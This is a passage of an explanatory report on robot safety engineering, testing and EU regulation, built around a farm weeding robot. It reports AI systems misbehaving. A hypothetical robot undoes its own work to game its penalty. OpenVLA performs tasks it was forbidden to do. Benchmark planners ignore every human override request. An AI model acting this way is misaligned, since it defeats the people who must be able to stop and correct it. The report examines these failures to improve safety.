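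The baseline also causes problems. If s₀ is the field as the robot found it, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as the grower parking a trailer there. If s₀ is the field as it would have been without the robot, the robot may have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose it earns points for pulling a seed tray out of a tractor's path. The tractor would have crushed the tray without the robot, so the robot can earn the points and then reduce its penalty by putting the tray back.

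Salge and Polani look at what people are able to do, and they use empowerment, the drive towards a wide range of reachable outcomes, to measure it. Formally,

E = max I(A; S′)

where A stands for the actions open to an agent over some period, S′ for what the agent senses at the end of it, and I for the information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. When every action has one certain result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A grower standing where four tracks meet can leave in four ways and has 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot parks across two of the tracks, the grower is down to 1 bit. A robot designed to keep the grower's empowerment high would wait somewhere else. It would also avoid injuring the grower, since an injured person can do less.

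Salge and Polani use related measures for the other two laws. Maintaining the robot's own empowerment resembles self-preservation, and keeping the robot responsive to a person's actions resembles obedience. None of this requires the robot to understand language.

Empowerment fails where having more options does not make someone better off. A visiting child has more options when the toolshed is unlocked and the pond gate is open, but is less safe. A robot that calculates only a few seconds ahead can also miss harm that develops slowly, such as bed 7 drying out on Thursday. Salge and Polani present their scenarios as proofs of principle and say that the method is not a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also treat safety, for now, as secondary to the robot's main mission, which makes empowerment unsuitable as an outer limit. Empowerment could still help a robot choose between two equally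 good places to park.

### Rules and prohibitions in words

In 2017, Salge and Polani wrote that no robot could act on an instruction such as "do no harm". Language models have since improved robots' ability to act on such instructions enough that researchers have returned to written rules.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules. They started from pictures of real places and hospital injury reports, and used text and image generators to produce situations in which a robot could do something undesirable. A language model drafted rules from this material, and the researchers assembled them into sets of different lengths, called constitutions. The model then amended the rules by generating a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer and rewriting the rule to cover it. For the weeding robot,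 a first draft might be "Never enter a bed where someone is working". The model might then generate the case of a grower kneeling at the far end of a 100-metre bed, and change the rule to "Never go within ten metres of someone working".

The researchers tested each rule set by putting it in a model's prompt, asking whether particular instructions would break the rules, and comparing the answers with human judgements. They used the ASIMOV benchmark, which covers about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. With the best generated rule set, the model's answers matched human judgements 87.7 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions, compared with 83.6 per cent with no rules. The headline figure for this rule set, 84.3 per cent, is an average that includes an adversarial version of the test. Generated rules also did better than rules written by people.

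The rules therefore removed about a quarter of the model's errors, but its answers still differed from people's on roughly one question in eight. Newer models would probably do better on both measures. The larger problem is that Sermanet and colleagues mostly measured judgement, and the models in Alt's experiment often acted unsafely even after pointing out the hazard.

A short set of rules leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long and specific one is more likely to contain rules that conflict or do not suit the place where the robot works. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, write their rules as conditions. For example, a robot may not touch a person while it is holding a knife but may do so at other times.

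A language-model planner can read a page of rules, but the vision-language-action model that moves the arm usually receives one short instruction, and a prohibition in that instruction may have no effect. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) showed this in November in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, using OpenVLA, an open model of this type. They used a simulated scene that allows ten different tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, so only the instruction determines which one the robot should do. They then forbade one task at a time, using five phrasings from "not" to "you must not".

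When told not to do a task, OpenVLA did it anyway in 95 of 120 runs (79 per cent), about as often as it succeeded when asked to do a task (78 per cent). In the other 25 runs, it stalled without completing anything, which is also how it failed on ordinary instructions. A simple detector could identify the word "not" perfectly in an early layer of the network, so the word did register, but it did not change the goal. When the researchers changed the instruction partway through a task, the robot followed the new one in only 35 per cent of 285 runs.

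The experiment covers one model in one scene, and that model's final training consisted of ten instructions, none containing a negation. The result therefore does not show that such models cannot learn what "not" means. Srivastava and Aqlan also tested only bans on whole tasks, not limits on how to do a task, such as "weed this bed but don't touch the lettuces".

There is good evidence that robots can learn to follow instructions about what not to do. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) took instructions such as "Give me a tool, except the knife" and paired each with the ordinary instructions that would satisfy it and the one it excludes. They then trained a small set of added layers to treat the negated instruction like one of the permitted ones, and left the rest of the network unchanged. With a model called π0.5, success on negated instructions rose from 2.6 to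 88.5 per cent in simulation and from 12.4 to 88.8 per cent on a real robot. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the job and respected the exclusion.

Li and colleagues trained the model for a known set of negated instructions, and it still failed about one time in nine. That improvement would be useful in a robot that fetches tools, but a deployer should not rely on it to keep a blade away from someone's hand. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that engineers should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction.

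### A safety filter

A safety filter is a separate layer that checks each planned action and blocks or changes unsafe ones. It sits between the planner and the motors, so it works the same way whether the planner misinterpreted a rule, failed to apply it or found a way around it. A filter can also be only a few lines long, which lets an engineer work out what it will do in every case it covers, whereas nobody can check every plan a language model might write.

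One useful filter limits how fast a robot may approach a person. Let d be the distance between them and d₀ the smallest gap allowed. The remaining margin is

h = d − d₀

and the filter has to keep h from falling below zero. Simply switching off the motors at h = 0 would be too late, because a moving robot needs room to stop. The filter instead lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size:

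dh/dt ≥ −k × h

The closing speed v is the rate at which d is shrinking, so dh/dt = −v. Substituting this gives the rule

v ≤ k × (d − d₀)

With a minimum gap of 2 metres and k = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach a person at 2 m/s from 6 metres away, at 0.5 m/s from 3 metres and not at all from 2 metres. If it starts 6 metres from a stationary person and always uses the full speed allowed, it will be about 3.5 metres away after two seconds and 2.5 metres away after four. It will keep getting closer to the 2-metre limit without crossing it.

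Engineers call h a control barrier function. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the filter selects the permitted command closest to the controller's original command. If the weeding robot is 3 metres from the grower and its planner sets an approach speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s. The filter would leave a planned speed of 0.3 m/s unchanged.

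The mathematics holds only if the robot can do what the rule requires. To stay within the limit from 6 metres away, the robot must initially brake at 1 m/s², which may be too much for a heavy machine on wet grass. A half-second delay in the camera software lets it travel up to a metre before it reacts. The closing speed also includes the other party's movement, so if the grower walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s from 3 metres away, the robot must back away at 0.9 m/s, which it cannot do with a hedge behind it.

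The filter also depends entirely on what the sensors and recognition software report. If the grower is kneeling under a green raincoat and the software labels the shape as foliage, the filter has no person to measure a distance to and lets the robot drive on at full speed. If the software reports the grower at 4 metres when the true distance is 3, the robot may approach at 1 m/s, twice the proper limit. Errors in the other direction leave work undone. If the software mistakes a scarecrow for a person, for example, the robot won't weed within 2 metres of it.

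The filter misses harms other than collisions even when every measurement is right. The robot can move the hose off bed 6, or pile weeds beside its charging dock, without coming near anybody. Each of these harms needs its own limit, such as a ban on leaving plant material within three metres of the charger, and somebody has to think of it. The filter would also have done little for the grower with a hand inside the jammed hoe, where the cameras may have no view. A switch that cuts power to the hoe whenever its cover is open would have protected the grower without any recognition software.

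For this reason a deployer needs several simple limits enforced by different means. The deployer can start from the robot's operating limits, which are the places, conditions, tasks and actions it is allowed. The weeding robot could have a map boundary that shuts off the wheel motors at the edge of the field, a cap on its speed, and a hoe that gets power only over a bed. These limits should also be given to the planner. Otherwise it will keep producing plans that the filter blocks, and the robot will repeatedly try to reach a bed beyond the boundary.

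### Limits that depend on the situation

Fixed limits are easy to check but fit some situations badly. A 2-metre gap is more than a farm worker needs when passing the robot on a track, but less than a parent would want around a toddler. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a hallway, where safe driving depends on whether the hallway is crowded and whether there is an emergency.

Their system, CORE, works out limits from what its camera shows. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, receives general guidance such as following the social norms of pedestrians. It then names the things that matter in the scene and attaches one of four spatial terms to each: on, near, around or between. For a wet-floor sign it should choose "around", because the sign marks a danger in the area and is more than an object to steer past. Other software finds the sign and the floor in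 the image and projects them onto a grid map of the surroundings. In each cell of the grid, CORE counts how often it has judged the spot safe or unsafe:

P(safe) = safe observations ÷ all observations

A cell with 18 safe observations and 2 unsafe ones scores 0.9. Cells that score above a chosen threshold make up the permitted area. The margin h is the distance to the edge of that area, and a filter like the one derived above keeps the robot inside it.

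In simulation and on real robots, CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that do not reason about context, and it performed nearly as well as a version that was given the true context. On the farm's open day, a robot with this ability might avoid the whole area around a picnic blanket, even if no engineer had written a rule about picnics.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the filter now contains a large model that can misjudge the scene, which is the kind of error a filter outside the planner should guard against. Ravichandran and colleagues' guarantee assumes that CORE recognises an unsafe area before the robot enters it, and they note that missed detections can severely weaken safety. The guarantee is also a probability across many settings, with a share of the risk set aside for the worst ones, where the model cannot make reliable detections. It therefore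 gives little assurance to a deployer whose site is one of those.

The model should be able to tighten the fixed limits but never loosen them. The weeding robot could then choose to stay 5 metres from a toddler, but it could not come within 2 metres of anyone, however the model interpreted the scene. It will therefore sometimes keep its distance when approaching would help, for example when somebody has fallen and calls for it to bring a phone. Only a person, or a separate mechanism that engineers had tested for that purpose, could make an exception in an emergency.

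### Stopping or continuing to a safe state

When a filter finds no acceptable action, or a part fails, the robot usually stops. CORE's method relies on this option, since its calculation always has a solution only because the robot can always be commanded to stand still. Stopping is mostly reasonable for a small wheeled robot in a hallway. Salge and Polani object to treating shutdown as a general solution, because a robot may be doing something vital when the power goes off, and sometimes it has to act to prevent damage.

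The robot needs to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm. It should stop at once if the danger comes from its own movement or tools. But if the danger comes from where the robot is standing, what it is holding or what it has left switched on, stopping prolongs it, as when a kitchen robot freezes halfway through a recipe with the burner on.

Suppose the weeding robot detects a fault in its hoe while crossing a farm track, with 3 metres to go. At half a metre per second, it needs six seconds to get clear. A tractor doing 18 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in that time. If the tractor is more than 30 metres away, the robot should switch off the hoe, finish crossing and wait on the verge. If the fault is in the cameras, finishing the crossing would mean driving blind, so it is probably better to stop with its warning lights on.

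For each stage of the work, the designer can specify beforehand which state is safe, how the robot gets there, which parts must still be working and how long the attempt may take before the robot stops. The planner should not make these decisions in the moment, since it may be what has gone wrong. Specifying this in advance is harder for a robot that chooses its own subgoals, because it can get into situations the designer did not list. One remedy is to make the planner identify a safe state for each step before the filter allows the step to begin. For instance, the robot could not pick up a full container until it had found a flat surface within reach where it could put the container down.

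There is a good case for keeping such manoeuvres few and short, because each one adds a behaviour that can go wrong, and it runs when something has already gone wrong. Stopping is simple and easy to test, and it is nearly always safer for a slow, light machine on level ground. The argument for continuing is stronger for machines that carry people, hot liquids or heavy loads, or that cross places where other vehicles are moving.

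People also need to be able to choose between a planned stop and an immediate one. A grower who wants the robot out of the way before lunch can ask it to finish the row and park. But if the grower's hand is in the hoe, they need a separate button that cuts power to the tool immediately, without waiting for the robot to work out the best place to stop.

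## Testing the robot and judging the remaining risk

Limits and stop buttons reduce the harm a robot can do, but some risk, called residual risk, always remains after all protective measures are in place. Before the weeding robot works near people, the grower needs an estimate of that risk and a reason for accepting it. The steps, in order, are to list the hazards, test in simulation, test on a closed site, and then widen the robot's use in stages.

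### Listing hazards when the subgoals are unknown

The grower can list the outcomes that must not happen and the commands through which the robot could cause them, even though nobody can list every subgoal the robot will set itself. The weeding robot may come up with thousands of subgoals, but it acts on all of them by turning its wheels, running its hoe and moving its arm and gripper.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established method, starts from the components. Engineers ask how each one could fail and what would follow. For example, mud on a camera lens could hide a person. A worn relay could keep the hoe running after a stop command. A cover switch stuck in the closed position could let the hoe start while someone's hand is inside.

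FMEA gives engineers less help with a robot whose parts all work. As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, engineers developed the older methods to predict accidents that start with an isolated component failure. Leveson, in the *STPA Handbook*, adds accidents that arise from unsafe interactions between components, none of which may have failed. Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from losses, such as an injured person or a ruined crop. Analysts then name the hazards that could lead to each loss and examine every command that could create one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out the four cases they check, applied here to the command that starts the hoe:

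| Case | What could happen in the field |
|---|---|
| The robot does not give the command | Weeds in bed 9 set seed |
| It gives the command when it should not | The hoe starts while the grower is clearing a jam |
| It gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The hoe starts on the footpath, before the robot reaches the bed |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The hoe runs past the end of the bed and cuts the hose |

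No row depends on a broken part or on a particular subgoal. The planner might start the hoe on the grower's hand because it is repeating bed 9 or because it is tidying up for Saturday's visitors. In either case, the constraint is that the hoe must not run while its cover is open. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the second row. A self-driving taxi in San Francisco misread its situation and pulled over, which is usually safe, when it should have stayed still, and it dragged a pedestrian.

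Evidence is mixed on whether FMEA or STPA finds more problems. Sulaman compared the two on a car's forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. Teikari, reviewing methods for the nuclear industry, reports that STPA has found faults in some systems that traditional methods missed. A collision avoidance system does one fixed job, so Sulaman's result is weak evidence about a robot that plans its own work. The grower's supplier should use both, since FMEA leads directly to the stuck cover switch and STPA to the badly timed command. Even together, they could miss some hazards, such as the robot opening its gripper and dropping dry weeds beside its charger, if nobody thinks to ask about them.

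### Simulation, a closed site and wider use

A robot that has learned its behaviour is also harder to analyse, because its neural network has no separate part for avoiding obstacles that an analyst could inspect. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases and tests each one in simulation under disturbances such as noisy sensors, delayed motors and wind. In its example, a delivery drone trained for 20 million time steps got past a tree in every run in still air and in a light breeze. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18.

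The drone's operating requirements said it must stay at least 25 centimetres from the tree, but it flew closer than that even in still air, in runs that counted as successes. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. That conclusion is generous, since about one run in twenty failed at that wind speed. They then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but do not report how the retrained drone performed.

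A pass in simulation also needs a label showing how hard the test was. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) rate the difficulty of conditions such as rain, fog and light on a common scale up to 100, and certify a drone only up to the rating of the easiest condition in the run. By this rule, a weeding robot that recognises a kneeling person in thick fog at noon has passed only an easy test, because the light was good. Their combined score leaves out failed items, so it can make a worse run look better to a buyer who ignores the accompanying confidence figure. In their worked example, one failure raises the score from 30 to 80 while confidence drops from 100 to 50 per cent.

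Simulation can also help a developer choose between protective measures before building them. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, modelled a farm robot, its perception system and the people nearby. They used the model to calculate how much a more expensive object detector and a more elaborate warning system would each reduce the risk.

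A simulator contains only the hazards its makers put in, so the next step is to test the robot in a real, fenced field with nobody inside. The supplier can stage the listed hazards there many times, such as a dummy kneeling under a green raincoat, a jammed hoe with its cover open, or a stop command sent from the far corner. The supplier should also vary the instructions and log every subgoal the robot sets.

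The grower can use that log to estimate roughly how often the robot will set a new kind of subgoal. Suppose the log holds 500 subgoals, ten of which are of a kind that occurred only once. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, by which about 10 ÷ 500, or 2 per cent, of future subgoals in the same conditions will be of a kind not yet seen. A robot that sets 50 subgoals a day would then produce a new kind about once a day. The grower can't tell from the rule whether the new kinds will be dangerous, but a robot with that record still needs someone watching it.

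Use in the open field can then expand in steps: one bed with the grower alongside, the whole field under supervision, the whole field with the robot working alone and the gates locked, and only after that the hours when children walk along the track. *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform* (Moraru, Zhivkov and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar steps for a real weeding robot and ties each one to the users' confidence in it. Confidence affects whether people will use the robot, but it is a poor measure of safety. A month of good work in dry weather will make a grower confident without showing how the robot performs in rain. It is better to decide in advance how many clean trials each step requires and which events send the robot back a step.

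### How many clean trials are enough

Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most of the weeding robot's mistakes would be missed weeds, so the grower needs a separate rate for each serious failure, such as not stopping for a person.

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

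(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. For small n the shortcut is too pessimistic, and the exact formula is better:

| Clean trials | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A robot with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without failing, so 300 clean trials support the statement "below 1 per cent". The true rate could be much lower. Supporting "below 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 clean trials. By the same reasoning, a perfect score in 20 runs, such as the drone's in still air, is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent.

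A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the supplier would need about 475 trials to support a claim of "below 1 per cent". A supplier that fixes the fault can remove the failure from the record only if it also removes the clean trials, because they tested the robot before it was repaired.

The arithmetic also depends on what counts as a trial. Ten thousand strokes of the hoe along one bed in one afternoon share the same light, soil and software, so they can't be counted as 10,000 independent trials. For stopping near people, the natural unit is one encounter with a person. If the robot has 20 encounters a day in ordinary use, 30,000 of them will take 1,500 working days. Staging 200 a day on the closed site would cut this to 150 days, if the dummies, clothing, angles and weather vary enough for the encounters to count as separate trials.

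Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters may be too high. Over a season of 200 days at 20 encounters a day, that rate gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure. Testing the whole robot is therefore a slow way to show that a severe accident is very rare. Two separate protections are quicker to test. If a camera system and a pressure-sensitive bumper each pass 300 trials without a failure, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same encounter is below 1 in 10,000, based on those 600 trials. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because mud thrown up by the wheels could cover the camera and clog the bumper at the same time.

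### Retesting after the robot or the field changes

The bound applies to the robot as tested, in the conditions of the trials. If the robot learns overnight, its failure rate may be different in the morning, and the old trials give no bound on the new rate. The same is true if the robot stays the same but its surroundings change, as they did when the grower sowed clover in July. A single total can hide how few trials took place in some conditions. If 270 of 300 clean trials took place in dry weather and 30 in rain, the bound for rain alone is 9.5 per cent.

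A robot that learns continuously never stays the same long enough to build up a useful number of trials. The supplier can avoid this by switching learning off while the robot works, collecting the data and releasing updates in batches, each of which counts as a new version. An update can bring new skills and new ways to misuse them, so retesting has to start with a review of the list of hazards. In their method, Senczyszyn and colleagues return to dividing up the mission after each round of retraining and look again for unsafe actions. Simulated tests are cheap enough to repeat in full. On the closed site, the count of clean trials starts again from zero for every hazard the update could affect. Trials of the cover switch still count if the switch cuts the power directly, since no software update can change that.

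The same applies when a supplier remotely replaces the language-model planner, perhaps without the grower noticing. For a new season, crop or site, the grower should return to an earlier step of the ladder and repeat the trials that the change affects.

Suppliers can object that this throws away good evidence and delays improvements, including safety fixes. A small update to a well-tested robot is indeed probably less risky than a new robot. But how much less depends on how similarly the two versions behave, which the 3/n rule cannot establish and which is hard to judge in a neural network. A reasonable compromise is to install an urgent fix at once and have someone watch the robot until it has passed its trials again.

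### What benchmark scores add

A benchmark puts different robots or planners through the same tests, so a buyer can compare them. Most measure whether the robot finishes its task, and some, such as the ASIMOV benchmark, test its judgement of what is undesirable. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether people can keep a robot under control. Its seven dimensions are whether the robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use, copes with worsening conditions, recovers properly from failures, follows its rules in new settings, still follows them after a software upgrade, responds when a person overrides it, and leaves a complete record.

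In one worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it cannot see, and it needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet of fragile items. The robot fails the test if it opens the cabinet without approval, even if it delivers the mug. If it asks, waits 1.2 seconds for approval and then opens the cabinet, it completes the task and passes the test.

The experiment tested four planners on five of the seven dimensions, using 25 simulated household scenarios per dimension. One planner picks the actions most likely to work, another is designed only to finish the task, a third writes its own code, and the fourth is a task planner with added checks on permissions, software versions and changing conditions.

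| Planner | Tasks completed | Overall governance score (0 to 1) | Override requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks workable actions | 89.6% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Aims only at the task | 89.6% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Writes its own code | 88.0% | 0.64 | 40% |
| Has added checks | 69.6% | 0.94 | 100% |

The first three planners look equally good when judged by completed tasks, and the fourth looks worst. In the override scenarios, the two planners that ignored every human request completed all their tasks, while the one that obeyed completed 52 per cent. A grower who chose a robot by its completion rate could get one that ignores orders to stop.

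There are several reasons to discount the fourth planner's high score. Qin and colleagues wrote both the benchmark's rules and the checks that enforce them, and two of the other planners are simplified imitations of published designs. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, so those scenarios were probably too easy. The paper also gives two different figures, 40 and 88 per cent, for how often the code-writing planner noticed changed conditions. Finally, no failures in 25 scenarios is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent.

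Nobody has yet shown that robots with high scores cause fewer accidents, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. An average can also hide a weakness that matters on a particular site. For example, the planner with added checks scored only 0.32 for adapting its plans after an upgrade. A benchmark like this is more useful for rejecting a robot, such as one that ignores overrides, than for approving one.

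### The case for acceptable misalignment

Testing can estimate the remaining risk, but it cannot determine whether that risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues address that question. They use "misalignment" to mean robot behaviour that departs from human values, and they argue that nobody can rule it out completely.

One approach they consider is to build a robot that is itself a moral agent and chooses to do right. Engineers don't know how to do this, it might require something like consciousness, and the robot could still arrive at values different from ours. The other approach is to give the robot a set of values, which somebody must choose on behalf of people who had no say. Like written rules, these values may be too vague or conflict with each other. People's values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to capture all the background assumptions and exceptions.

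These arguments are strongest for a general-purpose robot. Hardly anyone disputes that a hoe should stay away from hands, so for the weeding robot the obstacle is mostly technical and may shrink. Still, van Lier and colleagues need only the weaker claim that some failures will remain, and the arithmetic of testing supports it, because no number of clean trials brings the bound down to zero. They add that a robot can be very closely aligned and still do one thing that people find intolerable. They therefore ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, and give three conditions:

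- **The risk is limited.** Likelihood and severity both count, and so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms add up. Frequent damage to lettuces may pass, but a small chance of a child losing a hand may not.
- **The risk is justified.** This depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. A low risk can still be unfair if it all falls on seasonal pickers while the grower takes the profit.
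- **The judgement stays open to revision.** Van Lier and colleagues compare playground equipment that was safe when it was built and now burns children in hotter summers.

To meet these conditions, they propose four stages:

1. In *system alignment*, developers make the robot robust and match its appearance to its abilities, for instance by removing eyes that cannot see.
2. In *context alignment*, a group of experts lists what could go wrong in a particular setting and rates how likely and how severe each incident would be. It can accept the risk, reject it or demand changes to the robot or its surroundings.
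3. In *normative alignment*, an organisation such as a hospital or museum introduces the robot gradually, phases out unwanted behaviour and draws up an envelope of permitted behaviour.
4. In *individual alignment*, private users get the robot, which can learn only within that envelope. Licences, insurance and a team that can remove a faulty robot deal with the remaining cases.

The aim is for people to anticipate roughly how a robot may surprise them, as they do with animals. A dog is unpredictable, but its body limits what it can do, and its past behaviour gives people some idea of what to expect. The comparison is weaker for robots that receive software updates, because one faulty update can change thousands of them overnight, and owners may then be misled by their experience with the previous version.

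### Who consents and who can stop the trial

The four stages amount to what van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a social experiment. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Better prediction helps only partly, because some effects appear only in use. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and keeping the ability to stop. He derives 16 conditions from the ethics of medical research and intends them to guide debate rather than serve as a checklist.

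Consent is harder to get here than in medicine. The grower can agree to the trial, but the children on the track and the neighbour with the adjoining field are also exposed to it. Asking everyone for consent would give each person a veto, and nobody can fully inform them about risks that are still unknown. Van de Poel instead proposes that a democratically legitimate body approve the trial, with safeguards against a majority imposing the risk on a few. The people affected must be able to influence the trial and withdraw from it, and vulnerable people must be excluded or given extra protection.

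A local council vote seems excessive for a single vegetable field, though it might suit a fleet working along public paths. The right to withdraw is harder to meet. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to workplaces, where people who withdraw may lose their jobs. A picker who does not want to work beside the robot can withdraw freely only if the grower offers other work at the same pay.

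Van Lier and colleagues suggest an expert group of domain specialists, practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. They do not say who appoints the members, who pays them or how they settle disagreements. The people most exposed to the robot are not guaranteed a place, although a picker probably knows better than an ethicist how often people reach into a jammed machine. The group also works from the developer's documentation, so it needs the power to demand raw test records and order new tests.

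The largest gap in Van Lier and colleagues' proposal is that it does not specify who would oversee the stages. Van de Poel requires a clear division of responsibility for monitoring and stopping the experiment. If the farm trial stops, the grower may lose part of the harvest and the supplier may lose a sale. Anyone in the field should therefore be able to stop the robot at once, and someone with no money at stake should decide whether the trial resumes. Written rules make that decision easier. Under such rules, the trial might end if a running tool touches a person, the robot crosses the boundary, or it misses two stop commands in a month.

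Accepting some misalignment could also weaken the incentive to prevent it. Once a developer knows which failure rate will pass, further improvement costs money without helping to win approval. Van Lier and colleagues partly answer this by requiring developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible before anyone judges the remaining risk. This works only if someone outside the company decides what is reasonable and tightens the limit when safer methods become affordable.

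The usual alternative, making robots as aligned as possible, also has an incentive problem. A developer can claim that almost any robot is as well aligned as current methods allow, and the expert group then has no agreed level of risk at which to refuse it. A published risk limit gives the group grounds for refusal, so on balance it probably creates more pressure to prevent harm, provided the group sets the limit before seeing the test results.

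## Meeting legal duties before the robot is used

The robot must meet legal requirements before it is sold or used, even if the grower and an expert group agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the European Union, most of the duties that apply before first use fall on the manufacturer. The grower should know them too, because a deployer who builds or substantially alters a robot takes on those duties.

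### The Machinery Regulation

The main law for a weeding robot is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive applies, and dealers may still sell machines after that date if manufacturers lawfully put them on the market under the directive. The Regulation excludes tractors, road vehicles and research machines built for temporary laboratory use, among other products.

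Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess the risks of its intended use and any foreseeable misuse. It must remove hazards by design if it can, protect people from those that remain, and tell users about any remaining risk. It then compiles a technical file, completes the required conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. If a national authority later finds that a compliant machine still endangers people, the authority must order the manufacturer to remove the risk or take the machine off the market.

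The definition of misuse covers only what people do. The manufacturer has to assess hazards from what a robot might come to do by itself if they are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the "intended evolution" of its behaviour.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy, but it doesn't define the phrase. The control system must keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

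When a robot chooses its own subgoals, whether they fall within its task depends largely on how the manufacturer defines that task. Moving the irrigation hose is arguably outside a weeding robot's task if the task is "removing weeds from planted beds", but inside it if the task is "maintaining the field", which covers almost anything else as well. The Regulation does not specify how narrow the definition must be, so a buyer should read the definition in the instructions closely.

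An outside organisation must assess the robot only if a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the hoe. The assessment covers only that system. The European Union explains in its recitals that such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to networks, which might make harm much more likely and more severe.

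The planner that chooses subgoals does not normally perform a safety function. A manufacturer can therefore sell a robot without outside assessment, even if its planner learns every day, as long as fixed software detects people and stops the tools. This makes sense for hazards that a safety filter can catch, but nobody outside the company has to check whether the planner might dry out bed 7 or pile weeds beside the charger.

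It is also unclear whether a neural network that the manufacturer trains before sale and then freezes counts as self-evolving. The recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but its behaviour came from learning. Intertek (2025) favours a reading that can include systems trained before deployment, though as a testing company it stands to gain work from a broad reading.

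The European Commission is writing a guide that may settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, four chapters were available by November 2026, but the editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines. A supplier whose person detector is a frozen network would be wise to get an outside assessment, because if the broad reading is right, it cannot lawfully sell the robot without one.

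### Remote supervision of mobile machines

The European Union requires an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed, protected zone, to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or to do both if the risks require it. A machine with a remote supervisor must also have a "supervisory function", which gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the work and alerts them when something dangerous or unforeseen happens. The machine must not be able to run while this function is off.

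The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, that condition applies even to a stop command, although under another provision nothing may impede stopping.

The supervisor also can't use this function to steer the robot through a difficult job or give it a better plan. The Regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the control signal is lost. A supplier that relies on remote staff to help its robots must therefore meet the requirements for both supervision and remote driving.

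### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage risks throughout the system's life and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully determine how to make that judgement. The system must log events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it safely. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

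None of these duties applies yet, and most will never apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because standards and national authorities were late. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

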